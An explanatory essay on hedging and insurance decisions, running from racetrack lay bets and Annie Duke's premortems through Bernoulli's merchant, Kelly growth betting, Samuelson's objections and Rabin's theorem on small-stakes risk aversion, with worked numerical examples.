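# Hedging your bets: when it is worth paying to soften bad outcomes

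## What a hedge is, from the racetrack to Annie Duke

To hedge is to give something up now so that a bad outcome, if it comes, does less damage. A homeowner hedges by buying fire insurance, an exporter by fixing an exchange rate months ahead, and an actor by keeping up a teaching licence. None of these makes the bad outcome less likely. An insured house can still burn down, but its owner receives money afterwards. What people give up to hedge against small risks adds up over a lifetime, and gamblers, economists and writers on decision-making have given different advice about how much to hedge and against what.

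### The word and the bet

The verb "hedge" comes from the hawthorn hedges that enclosed land, and Martin, in *Hedge your bets*, an entry on his Phrase Finder website, derives the financial sense from that idea of a limit. People first used it for debts, when an old, doubtful debt was included in a new and larger one. In Ben Jonson's comedy *The Devil Is an Ass* (1616), a character who wants a ring worth fifty or sixty pounds tells the goldsmith Gilthead to make it a hundred and "hedge in the last forty that I owe you". The verb was applied to bets later in the century. The prologue to *The Rehearsal*, a satire by the Duke of Buckingham first staged in 1671, dares the critics to do their worst, since "like a Rook, I have hedg'd in my Bet" (a rook was a cheat). By 1748 a general English dictionary gave the verb the sense of securing or re-insuring a dangerous debt, voyage or wager.

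"Hedge" also has an older sense, to dodge. Shakespeare's Falstaff admits that he is sometimes obliged "to shuffle, to hedge and to lurch", and Martin still gives avoiding commitment as the first meaning of "hedge your bets". To hedge in this sense is to decline to take a position. The question of price arises only for the racing bettor, who has already taken a position and pays to limit what he can lose.

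His method starts with an early bet, say £20 on a horse at 5 to 1. He would win £100 at those odds. Suppose the horse then becomes more popular with bettors and its odds shorten to 3 to 1. He can now "lay" the horse, which means taking the bookmaker's side of a bet. He accepts another person's £20 and promises to pay £60 if the horse wins. If it does, he collects £100 on the first bet, pays out £60 on the second and finishes £40 ahead. If it doesn't, he loses his own £20, keeps the other person's £20 and finishes level. Racing men also called this "getting out".

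He can no longer lose money. The cost of this safety depends on the horse's true chance of winning. The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If the horse wins one time in four, the original bet is worth 0.25 × £100 − 0.75 × £20 = £10, and the hedged position is worth 0.25 × £40, which is also £10. The hedge costs nothing on average, because 3 to 1 is the fair odds for a horse with a 25% chance. If the true chance is 30%, the original bet is worth £16 and the hedged position £12, so the hedge costs £4. If the true chance is 20%, the original bet is worth £4 and the hedged position £8, so the second bet would be worth making even if he had no first bet to protect.

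He could also lay £90 against the horse instead of £60, by accepting a £30 bet at 3 to 1. He then makes £10 whether or not the horse wins.

| Position | Horse wins | Horse loses | Average, 25% chance | Average, 30% chance | Standard deviation, 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 at 5 to 1, no hedge | +£100 | −£20 | £10 | £16 | £55 |
| Same, laying £60 at 3 to 1 | +£40 | £0 | £10 | £12 | £18 |
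| Same, laying £90 at 3 to 1 | +£10 | +£10 | £10 | £10 | £0 |

The last column shows what he gets for his money. Variance measures how widely the possible results spread around their mean, and is calculated as the average squared distance from it. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read because it is in pounds. If the horse has a 30% chance of winning, the £60 hedge cuts the standard deviation to a third and lowers the expected value by £4. The £90 hedge removes the spread and lowers the expected value by £6.

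The second bet can also be described as an insurance policy. The bettor puts up £60, which he loses if the horse wins. If the horse loses, he gets the £60 back plus another £20. He is paying a premium of £60, the up-front cost of the hedge, for a policy that pays £80 when the horse loses. If the horse has a 30% chance of winning, the average payout is 0.70 × £80 = £56. The net cost of the hedge is the premium minus the average payout. Here that is £4, the same expected value he gave up in the first calculation. The protection costs much less than the £60 premium because most of that money comes back on average. Whether £4 is a sensible price depends on how much the swings in his wealth matter to him, which is the subject of expected utility theory.

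### Prevention and diversification

Two other ways of dealing with risk are often called hedging. One is prevention, which makes the bad outcome less likely. Rewiring an old house lowers the chance of a fire, but insuring the house does not, and laying a horse does not change its chance of losing. Whether a measure is prevention or a hedge depends on which outcome one calls bad, so it helps to name the outcome first. A sprinkler system does not stop a fire from starting, so it is a hedge against fire, but it makes the building less likely to burn to the ground, so it is prevention if that is the bad outcome.

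Diversification means dividing a fixed stake among several risks that do not all fail together. Instead of putting £20 on one horse, the bettor might put £2 on each of ten horses in ten separate races. If each has a 30% chance and pays 5 to 1, his expected value is still £16, but his standard deviation falls from £55 to about £17, slightly less than with the £60 hedge. He still finishes the day behind about one time in seven. He also has to find ten horses as underpriced as the first, and their results have to be unrelated.

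Statisticians call that last condition low correlation. Correlation runs from −1, where two results always move in opposite directions, to +1, where they move in step. Diversification works as long as the correlations are well below +1. An offsetting bet, however, must pay out when the first bet loses. Backing and laying the same horse, for example, gives a correlation of exactly −1.

### Duke's three features

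Annie Duke turned this gambler's habit into general advice. She had trained in cognitive psychology at the University of Pennsylvania and, according to her publisher, Penguin Random House, won more than $4 million in tournament poker before retiring from it in 2012. Her first book on decisions, *Thinking in Bets* (2018), is mainly about why people judge decisions badly when luck intervenes. In *How to Make Better Decisions* (Jordan and Duke, 2022), a conversation with the venture investor Jeff Jordan recorded for the launch of her next book, she describes it as "mostly a 'why' book", with some exploration of method towards the end. The last chapter of *Thinking in Bets* covers scenario planning, backcasting (imagining success and working backward to its causes) and premortems, which are techniques for finding out what might go wrong. The definition of a hedge that readers associate with her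 comes from her second book on decisions.

In a chapter on the power of negative thinking in *How to Decide* (2020), Annie Duke writes that a hedge has three features. It reduces the impact of bad luck, it has a cost, and you hope never to use it.

The racing bet has the first feature on this list, since it reduces a £20 loss to zero. It has the second if "cost" means the premium. If "cost" means the net cost, the answer depends on the horse, and at a 25% chance there is none. The third feature fits the £60 hedge, because the bettor still prefers the horse to win, but not the £90 hedge, which leaves him no reason to care who wins. So people hope never to use a hedge when its protection is partial, as with fire insurance, and the bad outcome stays bad even after the payout. Most hedges in ordinary life are of this kind.

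Duke finds hedges by starting with a premortem, in which a person imagines having failed and asks why. The person picks a goal or decision and a reasonable period for it to play out, then imagines that it is the day after that period ends and things have gone badly. They list up to five reasons that lay in their own decisions and actions, then up to five that lay outside their control. Members of a team should do this separately before comparing lists, so that the first speaker does not influence everyone else's answers. The next step is to estimate the probability of each reason.

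The two lists call for different responses. An article on Annie Duke's website uses the example of a $100,000 grant that went to another group, and asks what the applicants could do now to make that less likely. This is prevention, and it suits the first list. The applicants can start earlier, or show a draft to someone who has sat on such a panel. These steps do little if the funder cuts its budget. To hedge against that, the applicants can spend a week on a proposal to a second funder, though this won't make the cut any less likely. In *How to Decide*, the reader first asks whether to change the goal or the decision, then looks for commitments that would block foreseeable bad behaviour, then plans how to react to setbacks, and only then turns to hedges for the bad luck that remains. In OSAM's *How to Decide*, an interview with the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy, Duke gave a shorter version,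 in which one asks of each imagined failure whether there is a way around it, how one will react if it happens, and whether a hedge is available.

Duke's evidence for negative thinking mostly supports prevention. She cites the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen, who found that among people trying to lose at least fifty pounds, those who imagined how they might fail lost 26 pounds more on average than those who only pictured success. Presumably they did so by eating less or exercising more, not by hedging. Duke also cites research suggesting that people find 30% more reasons for failure when they look back from an imagined future. This bears more directly on hedging, since people can't buy protection against something they haven't thought of, but the extra reasons may not be useful. Neither finding helps a reader decide which risks are worth paying to hedge.

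To decide when to hedge, Duke advised in the LaBossiere Podcast's *Annie Duke* episode, look up how often the bad outcome happens to people in the same situation. If the probability is higher than you can tolerate and the effects are bad enough, you put something in place to soften them. She applied this to some failures within a person's control as well as to luck. That is broader than the book's definition, but it seems right, since drivers insure against their own mistakes. She told O'Shaughnessy that a decision can have a positive expected value and still carry a greater risk of death than a person should accept, because someone who dies can't make any more bets.

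The test is a reasonable way to decide what to worry about, but it leaves out the price of the hedge. A hedge can be a bad buy even when the risk is intolerable, or cheap enough to be worth having even when the risk is bearable. Duke comes closest to a pricing rule in an aside about football. In Conversations with Tyler's *Annie Duke on Poker, Probabilities, and How We Make Decisions* (2020), the economist Tyler Cowen asked her whether a fan should bet on a favourite team or against it. Duke, who supports the Philadelphia Eagles, answered that payoffs can be emotional as well as monetary, so a bet on the opponent might buy some consolation. The fan would have to find the sum that made them indifferent between the results. But she doubted that any sum would make her happy to see the Eagles lose a Super Bowl. Experiments on fans have found much the same reluctance.

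### Getting out of a choice you cannot quit

One use Duke suggests for a hedge, in the conversation with Jordan, is to cancel the effect of a choice that can't be reversed. Much of her advice concerns reversibility, because people can decide faster when a bad choice is easy to leave, as renting a home is compared with owning one. But suppose an investor holds a stock she can't sell. If she buys an equal amount of another stock that is perfectly negatively correlated with it, the gains on one match the losses on the other, so she has in effect quit the position while still owning it. The bettor with a ticket at 5 to 1 does almost exactly the same thing when he lays the horse.

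Buying an equal amount of the second stock is right only if the two stocks move by equal percentages. The second purchase also cancels the gains on the first along with the losses, and the correlation has to be very close to −1 to remove much of the risk. For two equal holdings whose returns have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is 2σ²(1 + ρ). At ρ = −1 this is zero. At ρ = −0.8, which most people would call a strong negative relationship, it is 0.4σ², so the standard deviation is still 63% of that of the first stock alone. The investor has doubled her outlay to reduce the standard deviation by a little over a third. Duke adds that one has to think about the hedge before making a choice that cannot be undone, while there is still time to check that a suitable offset exists.

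In the same conversation she recommends pursuing several options in parallel, such as dating more than one person or testing two versions of a software feature on different users. This is closer to diversification than to hedging, though it also teaches you about the options. Her "decision stacking", making small reversible choices before a large irreversible one, is a way to gather information. It makes a bad choice less likely but doesn't reduce the harm from one.

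### Why people hedge badly

Duke thinks people buy too few hedges, and one reason she gives is regret. She told Cowen that people hope never to need a hedge, are glad of it when they do, and are otherwise sad to have had it. In Lochhead's *How to Decide*, an interview from around the time of the book's launch, she tied this to hindsight. Many futures are possible, but once people know which one happened, they see it as inevitable and "regret having done anything that would plan for any other future."

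In the racing example, if the horse wins, the hedged bettor has £40 where he might have had £100. He notices the missing £60, although on the 30% estimate the hedge cost him £4 on average when he bought it. Insurance against something that happens in one year out of a hundred will look like a waste of money in the other ninety-nine, even at a fair price. Duke calls judging a decision by how it turned out "resulting", and a person who judges hedges that way will cancel most of them. Her account is plausible, though she offered it in conversation and cited no experiment. Regret can also encourage hedging, because people who imagine their uninsured house burning down may buy a policy to avoid that regret.

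Her other explanation is identity. Cowen had observed that people who would never bet on their own divorce think it noble to buy life insurance. Duke compared fire insurance with the prenuptial agreement, a contract that settles before the wedding who gets what if the marriage ends. On the LaBossiere Podcast, she called the two hedges "the exact same thing." But a fire feels like bad luck, so insuring against it is emotionally easy, while a marriage is a matter of commitment and character, and people do not like to hedge against who they are. She also sees magical thinking, the sense that preparing for a failure predicts it or even causes it, though nobody thinks a fire policy will set the house alight. By her figures, about 40% of marriages end in divorce, but only about 5% of couples sign a prenuptial agreement.

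Fire insurance and prenuptial agreements are less alike than this comparison suggests. Mortgage lenders require fire insurance, as Duke herself mentions, so its popularity is weak evidence of how willingly people hedge. A couple with few assets also has little for a prenuptial agreement to protect. The larger difference is that an insurer does not mind what a purchase reveals about the customer's expectations, while a fiancé may mind very much. Earlier in the same interview, Duke says that betting reveals preferences and uncertainty, and that a husband who offered his wife odds on their divorce might do better to suggest counselling. Some of the reluctance she attributes to magical thinking therefore reflects a real risk of damaging trust. The agreement may still be worth that risk, and very likely is for a couple with a business or children from earlier marriages.

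Duke is even more critical of college coaches who tell their athletes not to have a backup plan. A professional career is a long shot, and good grades are the hedge if it fails. She thinks a coach who discourages them puts the team's interests ahead of the player's. Duke also calls the coaches' worry, that an athlete with a fallback will not try as hard, magical thinking. But unlike the fear of fire policies, this worry has an ordinary mechanism. Hours in the library are hours away from training, and athletes may push themselves less when failure would hurt them less. If so, the backup plan makes failure somewhat more likely as well as easier to bear, and that lower chance of success should be counted among its drawbacks, along with the hours it takes.

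## The case for paying: large losses, compounding and ruin

A hedge with a positive net cost leaves its buyer poorer on average, but it can still be worth buying because the average doesn't fully reflect what a large loss does to someone. One argument is that money matters more to the poor than to the rich, so a loss that makes someone poor hurts more than an equal gain would help. Another argument, which doesn't depend on how people value money, is that a large loss leaves less wealth to compound.

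### Bernoulli's merchant

The first argument comes from the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. His *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954) describes a very poor man with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thinks the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. A rule based only on the ticket's payoffs and their chances can't lead to both choices. Bernoulli therefore averages the utility of each result, meaning how much it matters to the person. Economists now call this average "expected utility".

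To put numbers on utility, Bernoulli assumes that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has. One ducat then means as much to someone with 1,000 ducats as ten do to someone with 10,000. If utility rises by dx/x when wealth rises from x to x + dx, adding up the steps gives the logarithm of wealth. The sure level of wealth that is as good as a gamble is then the product of the possible levels of wealth, each raised to the power of its probability.

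In Bernoulli's example, a merchant named Caius has bought goods in Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles in St Petersburg. At that time of year, five ships in a hundred sink on the way. The cheapest insurance costs 800 rubles, which Caius thinks is outrageous. The average payout is 500 rubles, so the insurance costs him 300 rubles on average.

Suppose a merchant has 3,000 rubles besides a cargo worth 10,000, which he can insure for 800. If he insures, he ends up with 12,200 rubles whatever happens. If he doesn't, he has a 95% chance of ending up with 13,000 and a 5% chance of ending up with 3,000. The average is 12,500, but Bernoulli treats the gamble as equal to a certain 13,000^0.95 × 3,000^0.05, or about 12,081 rubles. Insuring is worth about 119 rubles more, so the merchant should do it. If he has 20,000 rubles besides the cargo, insuring leaves him with 29,200, while sailing uninsured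 is worth about 29,398, so he should not insure. By Bernoulli's calculation, insurance is worth buying if he has less than 5,043 rubles besides the cargo. Bernoulli counts earning power as wealth, so a young merchant with little cash and good prospects may already have enough to go uninsured.

The contract also suits an insurer who is rich enough. An insurer with 14,243 rubles who covers the cargo ends up with either 15,043 or 5,043, the same two results that an uninsured merchant faces at the dividing line, so this insurer is indifferent too. The contract is worth about 275 rubles to an insurer with 100,000, nearly all of its average profit of 300, because the most he can lose is 9,200 and the logarithm is almost a straight line over that range. The merchant gives up 300 rubles on average to the insurer, yet both are better off. At a premium of 600, the merchant should buy if he has less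 than 20,478 rubles, and the insurer needs at least 29,878. Bernoulli writes that nobody, however rich, should sell the policy for less than 500.

Insurers can also pool risks. Covering one such ship gives an insurer an average profit of 300 rubles with a standard deviation of about 2,180. If he covers a hundred and they sink independently, his average profit grows a hundredfold, to 30,000 rubles, but the standard deviation grows only tenfold, to about 21,800. Lecture notes from Princeton University give the general result that the payout per member of a pool becomes almost certain as the pool grows. A war or a great storm would undo much of this advantage because it sinks many ships at once.

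A merchant can get some of this protection himself by dividing his goods between ships. Bernoulli's other trader, Sempronius, has 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats' worth of goods abroad, on a route where one ship in ten is lost. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if he sends them in one ship and 7,033 if he divides them equally between two. This diversification costs nothing extra if the second ship charges no more than the first. It makes sense to diversify before paying an insurer.

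### How much cover to buy

In the 1960s John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow each arrived at a shortcut for such calculations. The net cost that a person should accept to be rid of a risk is roughly

½ × A × σ²

where σ² is the variance of the person's wealth and A is their absolute risk aversion. A measures how sharply the utility curve bends, and is defined as −u″/u′, the second derivative of utility divided by the first, with the sign changed. For logarithmic utility it is simply one divided by wealth. The variance of Caius's uninsured cargo is 0.05 × 0.95 × 10,000², or 4.75 million. If he has 20,000 rubles besides, his average wealth is 29,500, and the formula gives an acceptable net cost of 81 rubles. The exact figure is 102. Either way, 300 is too much.

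Variance grows with the square of the stake, so a risk one tenth the size justifies a net cost only one hundredth as large. By this formula, everyday losses justify almost no net cost. Matthew Rabin's argument about small stakes starts from this point.

The same squaring affects how much cover to buy. Jan Mossin worked out the theory in 1968, and *Full Coverage for Minor, Recurrent Losses?* (2002) restates his results. Risk-averse people will pay more than the average payout for full insurance, and the amount they will pay falls as they grow richer if their absolute risk aversion falls too. But they should buy full cover only if the insurer charges no more than the average payout. *Mossin's Theorem for Upper-Limit Insurance Policies* (Schlesinger, 2006) summarizes the theorem as saying that the best choice is "less-than-full coverage" when the price includes a proportional surcharge.

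Suppose Caius has 3,000 rubles besides the cargo and can insure any share of the cargo at the same rate. Once nine tenths is insured, covering the last tenth has a net cost of 30 rubles, but removing the remaining risk is worth only about 2 rubles to him. His best choice is to insure about half, which is worth as much to him as a sure 12,285 rubles, compared with 12,200 for full cover and 12,081 for none. A merchant with 10,000 rubles is too rich to want the full policy but should still insure about a fifth of his cargo, because Bernoulli's dividing line applies only to an all-or-nothing offer.

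Caius can lose only one amount, the whole cargo. Most insurance covers losses of many sizes, so it matters which part of a loss the buyer keeps. Borch's *Optimal Insurance Arrangements* reports Arrow's proof that the best policy leaves the buyer a fixed deductible, the first part of any loss, and pays everything beyond it. The buyer therefore bears small losses in full but only the deductible on large ones.

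### Why variance misleads

The Arrow–Pratt formula works well when the possible loss is a small part of a person's wealth, but it can be badly wrong for the losses that people most need to hedge. The table shows the net cost that Caius should accept for full cover, calculated first exactly and then with the formula.

| Rubles besides the cargo | Acceptable net cost, exact | Acceptable net cost, by formula |
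|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 23 | 22 |
| 20,000 | 102 | 81 |
| 3,000 | 419 | 190 |
| 500 | 983 | 238 |
| 100 | 1,581 | 247 |

A merchant with 3,000 rubles who relied on the formula would refuse a policy that he ought to buy. The formula uses the curvature of utility at his average wealth, but logarithmic utility falls more and more steeply as wealth approaches zero, and losing a ship would leave a poor merchant on that steeper part of the curve.

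Variance also doesn't distinguish a rare large loss from a rare large gain. Caius's uninsured position has an average of 12,500 rubles and a standard deviation of 2,179. A coin toss to win or lose 2,179 rubles has the same average and spread, but he should pay 191 rubles to avoid it, less than half of what the voyage's risk justifies. A lottery that leaves him with 12,000 rubles and a 5% chance of 10,000 more also has the same average and spread, and he should pay only 131 rubles to avoid it. In Institutional Investor's *The backward art of investing money*, the economist Paul Samuelson wrote that the standard method of choosing investments by their averages and variances is guaranteed to work well only for the least risky bets. For a rare and very large loss, it is better to calculate what would be left afterwards.

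### The argument from compounding

All this depends on Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, and Caius might not value money that way. In *Insurance makes wealth grow faster*, Peters and Adamou (2015) object that if the utility function can be chosen freely, the theory can justify buying or refusing almost any policy. They prefer an argument based on how fast wealth grows, which goes back to John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs.

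In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagines a gambler who gets early but unreliable news of baseball results and can still bet at even money. Suppose the news is right 60% of the time. Staking everything on every game gives the highest average outcome, 6.2 times his starting capital after ten games. But he goes broke unless he wins all ten, and the chance of that is 0.6%. If he keeps betting this way indefinitely, he is certain to go broke.

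Suppose instead that he stakes a fixed fraction f of his capital each time. Each win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over many bets the growth rate settles down to

G = q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f)

where q is the chance of winning and p the chance of losing. G is highest when f = q − p. Here that is 20%, and the capital grows by about 2% a game. This gambler maximizes the average logarithm of his wealth, just as Bernoulli's merchant does. Kelly insists that the reason has "nothing to do with the value function which he attached to his money". Repeated gains and losses multiply, and the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so that the law of large numbers applies.

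Kelly also noticed that such a gambler will sometimes hedge with bets that lose money on average. In a race between three horses, for example, A has a 50% chance of winning, B 30% and C 20%. The bookmaker offers 2 to 1 on A and on B, and 6 to 4 on C. A £1 bet returns £1.50 on average on A but only 90p on B. A gambler who puts 30% of his capital on A gains 15% per race on average, and his long-run growth rate is 5.7%. If he also puts 10% on B, his average gain falls to 14% but his growth rate rises to 6.9%, because B pays in some of the races that A loses. Betting less on A instead would raise his growth rate to 5.9% at most.

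Peters and Adamou apply this reasoning to insurance. Their shipowner has $100,000 and sends out a ship that would cost $30,000 to replace. It arrives 95% of the time, and he then makes $4,000. An insurer will cover both the ship and the lost profit for $1,800. The average payout is $1,700, so the policy costs him an average of $100 a month, but it raises the growth rate of his wealth from 1.9% to 2.2% a month. If the voyages grow in proportion to the owner's wealth, after ten years a typical uninsured owner is about 10 times as rich as when he started, and a typical insured one about 13.6 times. Selling the policy also makes the wealth of an insurer with $1 million grow faster, though only by about 0.007% a month.

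Bernoulli's merchant gets the same answers as before. If the same proportions are at risk on each voyage, insuring makes his wealth grow about 1% faster per voyage when he has 3,000 rubles besides the cargo, and about 0.7% more slowly when he has 20,000. The dividing line is still 5,043 rubles, and the calculation doesn't assume that he likes safety. The risks don't have to be identical either. A fire this year and a lawsuit in ten years each multiply his wealth by some factor, and the logarithms of those factors add up.

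*Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026) gives the long-run growth rate of wealth that fluctuates in many small steps as the average return minus half the variance. This shortcut is the Arrow–Pratt formula with the risk aversion of logarithmic utility, and it is just as unreliable for a rare, huge loss.

The argument depends on compounding. Kelly gives the counterexample of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should take the bet with the highest average return. Losses that people can cover from next month's pay, without touching their savings, are closer to this case than to the shipowner's.

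### Ruin

Losing everything is the extreme case, because no later gain can make up for it. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, and the logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Bernoulli concluded in 1738 that someone who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however large the possible gain.

Repetition makes small chances of ruin serious. A person who runs a 1% risk of ruin every year has a 39% chance of being ruined within fifty years. Peters and Adamou point out that an insurer who cared only about average profit would accept any policy priced above its average payout, even if a single claim could exceed all the insurer's assets, and would eventually go bankrupt. Samuelson made a related point in *Risk and Uncertainty*: a person already at the minimum of subsistence might refuse any gamble that could lose money, even if offered a thousand rounds instead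 of a hundred.

Taken literally, the growth rule goes too far, because it treats any chance of losing everything, however small, as infinitely bad. In *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, a criticism of Peters, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) ask whether anyone with $10,000 would rather see it shrink to half a cent in three rounds than take a 99.9% chance of $10 million with a 0.1% chance of nothing. The growth rule favours the half cent. But few people ever face a true zero. Someone who goes bankrupt can usually still work, and Bernoulli would count that ability as wealth. For most people, the danger is a loss that would take many years to rebuild, and the growth rule gives such a loss a large but finite weight. Death does end the series of bets, as Duke said, but no payout helps the person who dies. People need prevention against that risk, and life insurance is a hedge for their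 family.

### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson spent decades arguing that growth is the wrong thing to maximize, though he never disputed the mathematics. He opens *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011) by conceding that the person who maximizes average log wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one" as the number of plays grows. He objected that being very likely to finish ahead is only one thing a person might want, and that how far ahead they finish and what happens in the unlikely cases also matter.

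One of Samuelson's examples, which Fight Finance's course notes reproduce, is a gamble that turns each dollar into $2.70 or 30 cents with equal chances. Someone who values every dollar equally would stake all their wealth each time, since the average return is 50%. Their typical wealth would then shrink by 10% a round. After twenty rounds, the average is more than 3,000 times the starting sum, but the typical result is about an eighth of it. Someone maximizing long-run growth would stake 42% of their wealth each time, and their typical wealth would grow by 10% a round. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, but the first accepts a likely loss for a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. In Institutional Investor, Samuelson also described a wife more cautious than her growth-maximizing husband, and saw no reason for her to copy him.

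Kelly had conceded much of this. He wrote that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich. Ziemba (2016) defends growth betting in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, but calls the objections "theoretically correct". He describes a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with a 14% advantage, run a thousand times from a starting capital of $1,000. Betting to maximize growth produced a median final capital of about $17,300, but the worst run ended with $18. Halving the stakes lowered the median to about $8,000 and raised the worst result to $145. It also cut the number of runs that ended with no gain from 130 to 46. Growth betting is therefore risky, and people who want more safety can get it by making smaller bets.

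In 2025, Peters and Hulme gave a bolder reply in *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*. They argue that because utility rises with wealth, the person whose wealth grows fastest must end up with the most utility. They consider an investor who can borrow without interest to buy an asset with an average return of 5% and a volatility of 20%. Her wealth grows fastest when she holds 1.25 times her wealth in the asset. A bold enough expected-utility maximizer holds more than 2.5 times, and then her wealth shrinks in the long run even though her expected utility keeps rising. This is a good warning to anyone who thinks averages describe what will happen to them. But it is a weak answer to Samuelson, because it repeats the point he had conceded. Over any finite number of years, an unlikely run of luck is still possible, and the bold investor has chosen to bet on one.

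*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) shows why unusual runs of good or bad years can still matter over a long horizon. Such runs become exponentially rarer as time passes, but their effect on wealth also grows exponentially, so they can still dominate expected utility. Very cautious investors end up planning for an unusually bad run, and bolder ones for an unusually good run. The paper takes no position on whether people should care so much about unlikely events, but it does note that unrealistic fears of ruin rule out extraordinary wealth, which is a loss to people who hedge too much.

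The dispute also concerns experimental evidence. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that no general theory of such decisions can leave out psychology. Peters, Hulme and nine others replied that this argument rested on a misunderstanding and that experiments supported their own approach. In the newest experiment, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, updated participants' wealth after every choice and varied the rules for how it changed. When the rules changed, participants adjusted their risk-taking in the direction that favours long-run growth. This suggests that people respond to compounding when they experience it, but it doesn't show that a cautious person should take more risk.

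The disagreement affects hedging decisions most when losses are middling. Suppose Caius can buy only the full policy at 800 rubles. Under the square-root utility that Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728, which is less cautious than the logarithm, he should insure only if he has less than about 540 rubles besides the cargo. The threshold is 5,043 rubles with the logarithm and about 15,300 with a utility of −1/wealth, which matches the caution of Samuelson's imaginary wife. Under all three, a merchant with 300 rubles should buy the policy and one with 50,000 should refuse it. Between those extremes, the growth argument supports using the logarithm's threshold, but a merchant who would accept slower growth in order to worry less can reasonably insure above it.

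## When a hedge is not worth its price

Almost everyone should leave small losses uninsured, by the same reasoning that leads a poor merchant to insure his cargo. Suppose a household with $50,000 faces a 5% chance each year of a $500 repair bill. The average loss is $25 a year. If the household has logarithmic utility, it should pay at most about 12 cents a year above that average to remove the risk, or about $1.20 above it if the household is ten times as risk-averse. No insurer can cover its costs on such a small margin, so any policy the household can buy will be too expensive.

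### Rabin's theorem

Many people dislike small risks and would refuse an even chance to lose $100 or gain $110. Economists used to explain this, as Bernoulli would have, by saying that an extra dollar matters less the richer you are. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, shows that this can't be the reason. An expected-utility maximizer who refuses that bet at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance to lose $1,000 or gain any sum, however large.

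To see why, let r be the utility she would lose if she lost $100. Since she refuses the bet, a gain of $110 is worth at most r to her. She would still refuse if she were $110 richer, so the next $110 is worth no more than the $100 she would then be risking. That $100 is the top part of the $110 she has just gained, where each dollar adds the least utility, so it is worth at most 10/11 of r. By the same reasoning, each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the one before. The total is therefore at most r + (10/11)r + (10/11)²r + … = 11r, so no prize of any size is worth more than 11r to her.

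Losses add up faster. Losing the first $100 lowers her utility by r, and losing the second lowers it by at least as much. She would still refuse the bet if she were $200 poorer, so losing a third $100 must hurt at least as much as gaining $110 would help. Each dollar of that gain would matter at least as much to her as a dollar of the first $100, so the third loss lowers her utility by at least 1.1r, and so does the fourth. The fifth and sixth each lower it by at least 1.21r, and this minimum grows by 10% with every further $200. Losing $1,000 therefore lowers her utility by at least 12.2r, which is more than any prize can be worth to her.

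Hardly anyone would refuse a coin toss that could win them a million dollars or lose them $1,000. The result also doesn't depend on her refusing the small bet at every level of wealth. In another of Rabin's examples, a person refuses an even chance to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever she has less than $350,000. With $340,000, she must then refuse an even chance to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670. With logarithmic utility, by contrast, she would refuse the original $110 bet only if she had $1,100 or less.

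Rabin thinks the real cause is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss from one's present position much more than one enjoys an equal gain. People also tend to judge each risk separately. He accepts that expected utility explains why people insure against large losses, so Bernoulli's threshold for the merchant still applies. But anyone who pays much more than the average payout to avoid a small loss needs another justification. Loss aversion is a doubtful one, because the yearly premium is also a loss.

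### Paying to avoid small losses

Deductibles are a good test because customers choose how much of a small loss to bear. In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, Sydnor (2010) found that most of the home insurance customers he studied chose low deductibles, even though the extra cover cost significantly more than its expected value. When he fitted the standard model of risk aversion to their choices, it implied implausibly high levels.

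Suppose an insurer charges $60 a year to lower a deductible from $1,000 to $500. The customer breaks even on the extra cover only if she claims about once every eight years. If she claims once every twenty years, the average payout is $25 a year and the net cost is $35. If she has $50,000, she would have to be about 60 times as risk-averse as Bernoulli's merchant to want the extra cover. Someone that risk-averse would also refuse to stake $600 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

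More recent figures suggest that home insurance in general is expensive. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Fed, puts the median expected loss at 28% of the premium, or 43% on an assumption generous to insurers. If 28 cents of each premium dollar come back on average, someone with logarithmic utility should bear any rare loss that leaves her with at least 28% of her wealth, and insure only the part of a larger loss beyond that point. With the more cautious utility of −1/wealth, she should still bear losses of up to 47% of her wealth. These figures are too high as practical advice, because part of the premium pays for fixed costs that a larger deductible wouldn't save, and few mortgage lenders would allow such large deductibles. But the median deductible is only about 0.3% of the home's recovery value, or $1,200 on a $400,000 home. Liberty Street Economics attributes the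 high premiums to households' risk aversion. That can explain why households insure against losing the house, but not why they also insure the first $500 of loss above such a small deductible.

Some people pay for cover they almost certainly can't use. Collier and Ragin (2018) examined nearly 180,000 flood policies and found many households that had insured their home for more than its estimated replacement cost. Damage exceeded that cost only 40 times. The excess cover was worth $1.53 per household on average, and those who bought it paid an extra $71.07. More than 30% of one insurer's customers bought excess cover, but only about 15% of another's did, so the seller may have influenced the decision.

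One defence of low deductibles is that some households can't find $500 at short notice. For them a $500 bill may mean taking out an expensive loan, or losing a job because the car stays broken, so the true loss is more than $500. In the invented example, that loss would have to reach $1,200 for the extra cover to break even. A household that short of cash will also miss the $60. It would usually do better to save the $60, which it could then use in any emergency and would keep if nothing happened.

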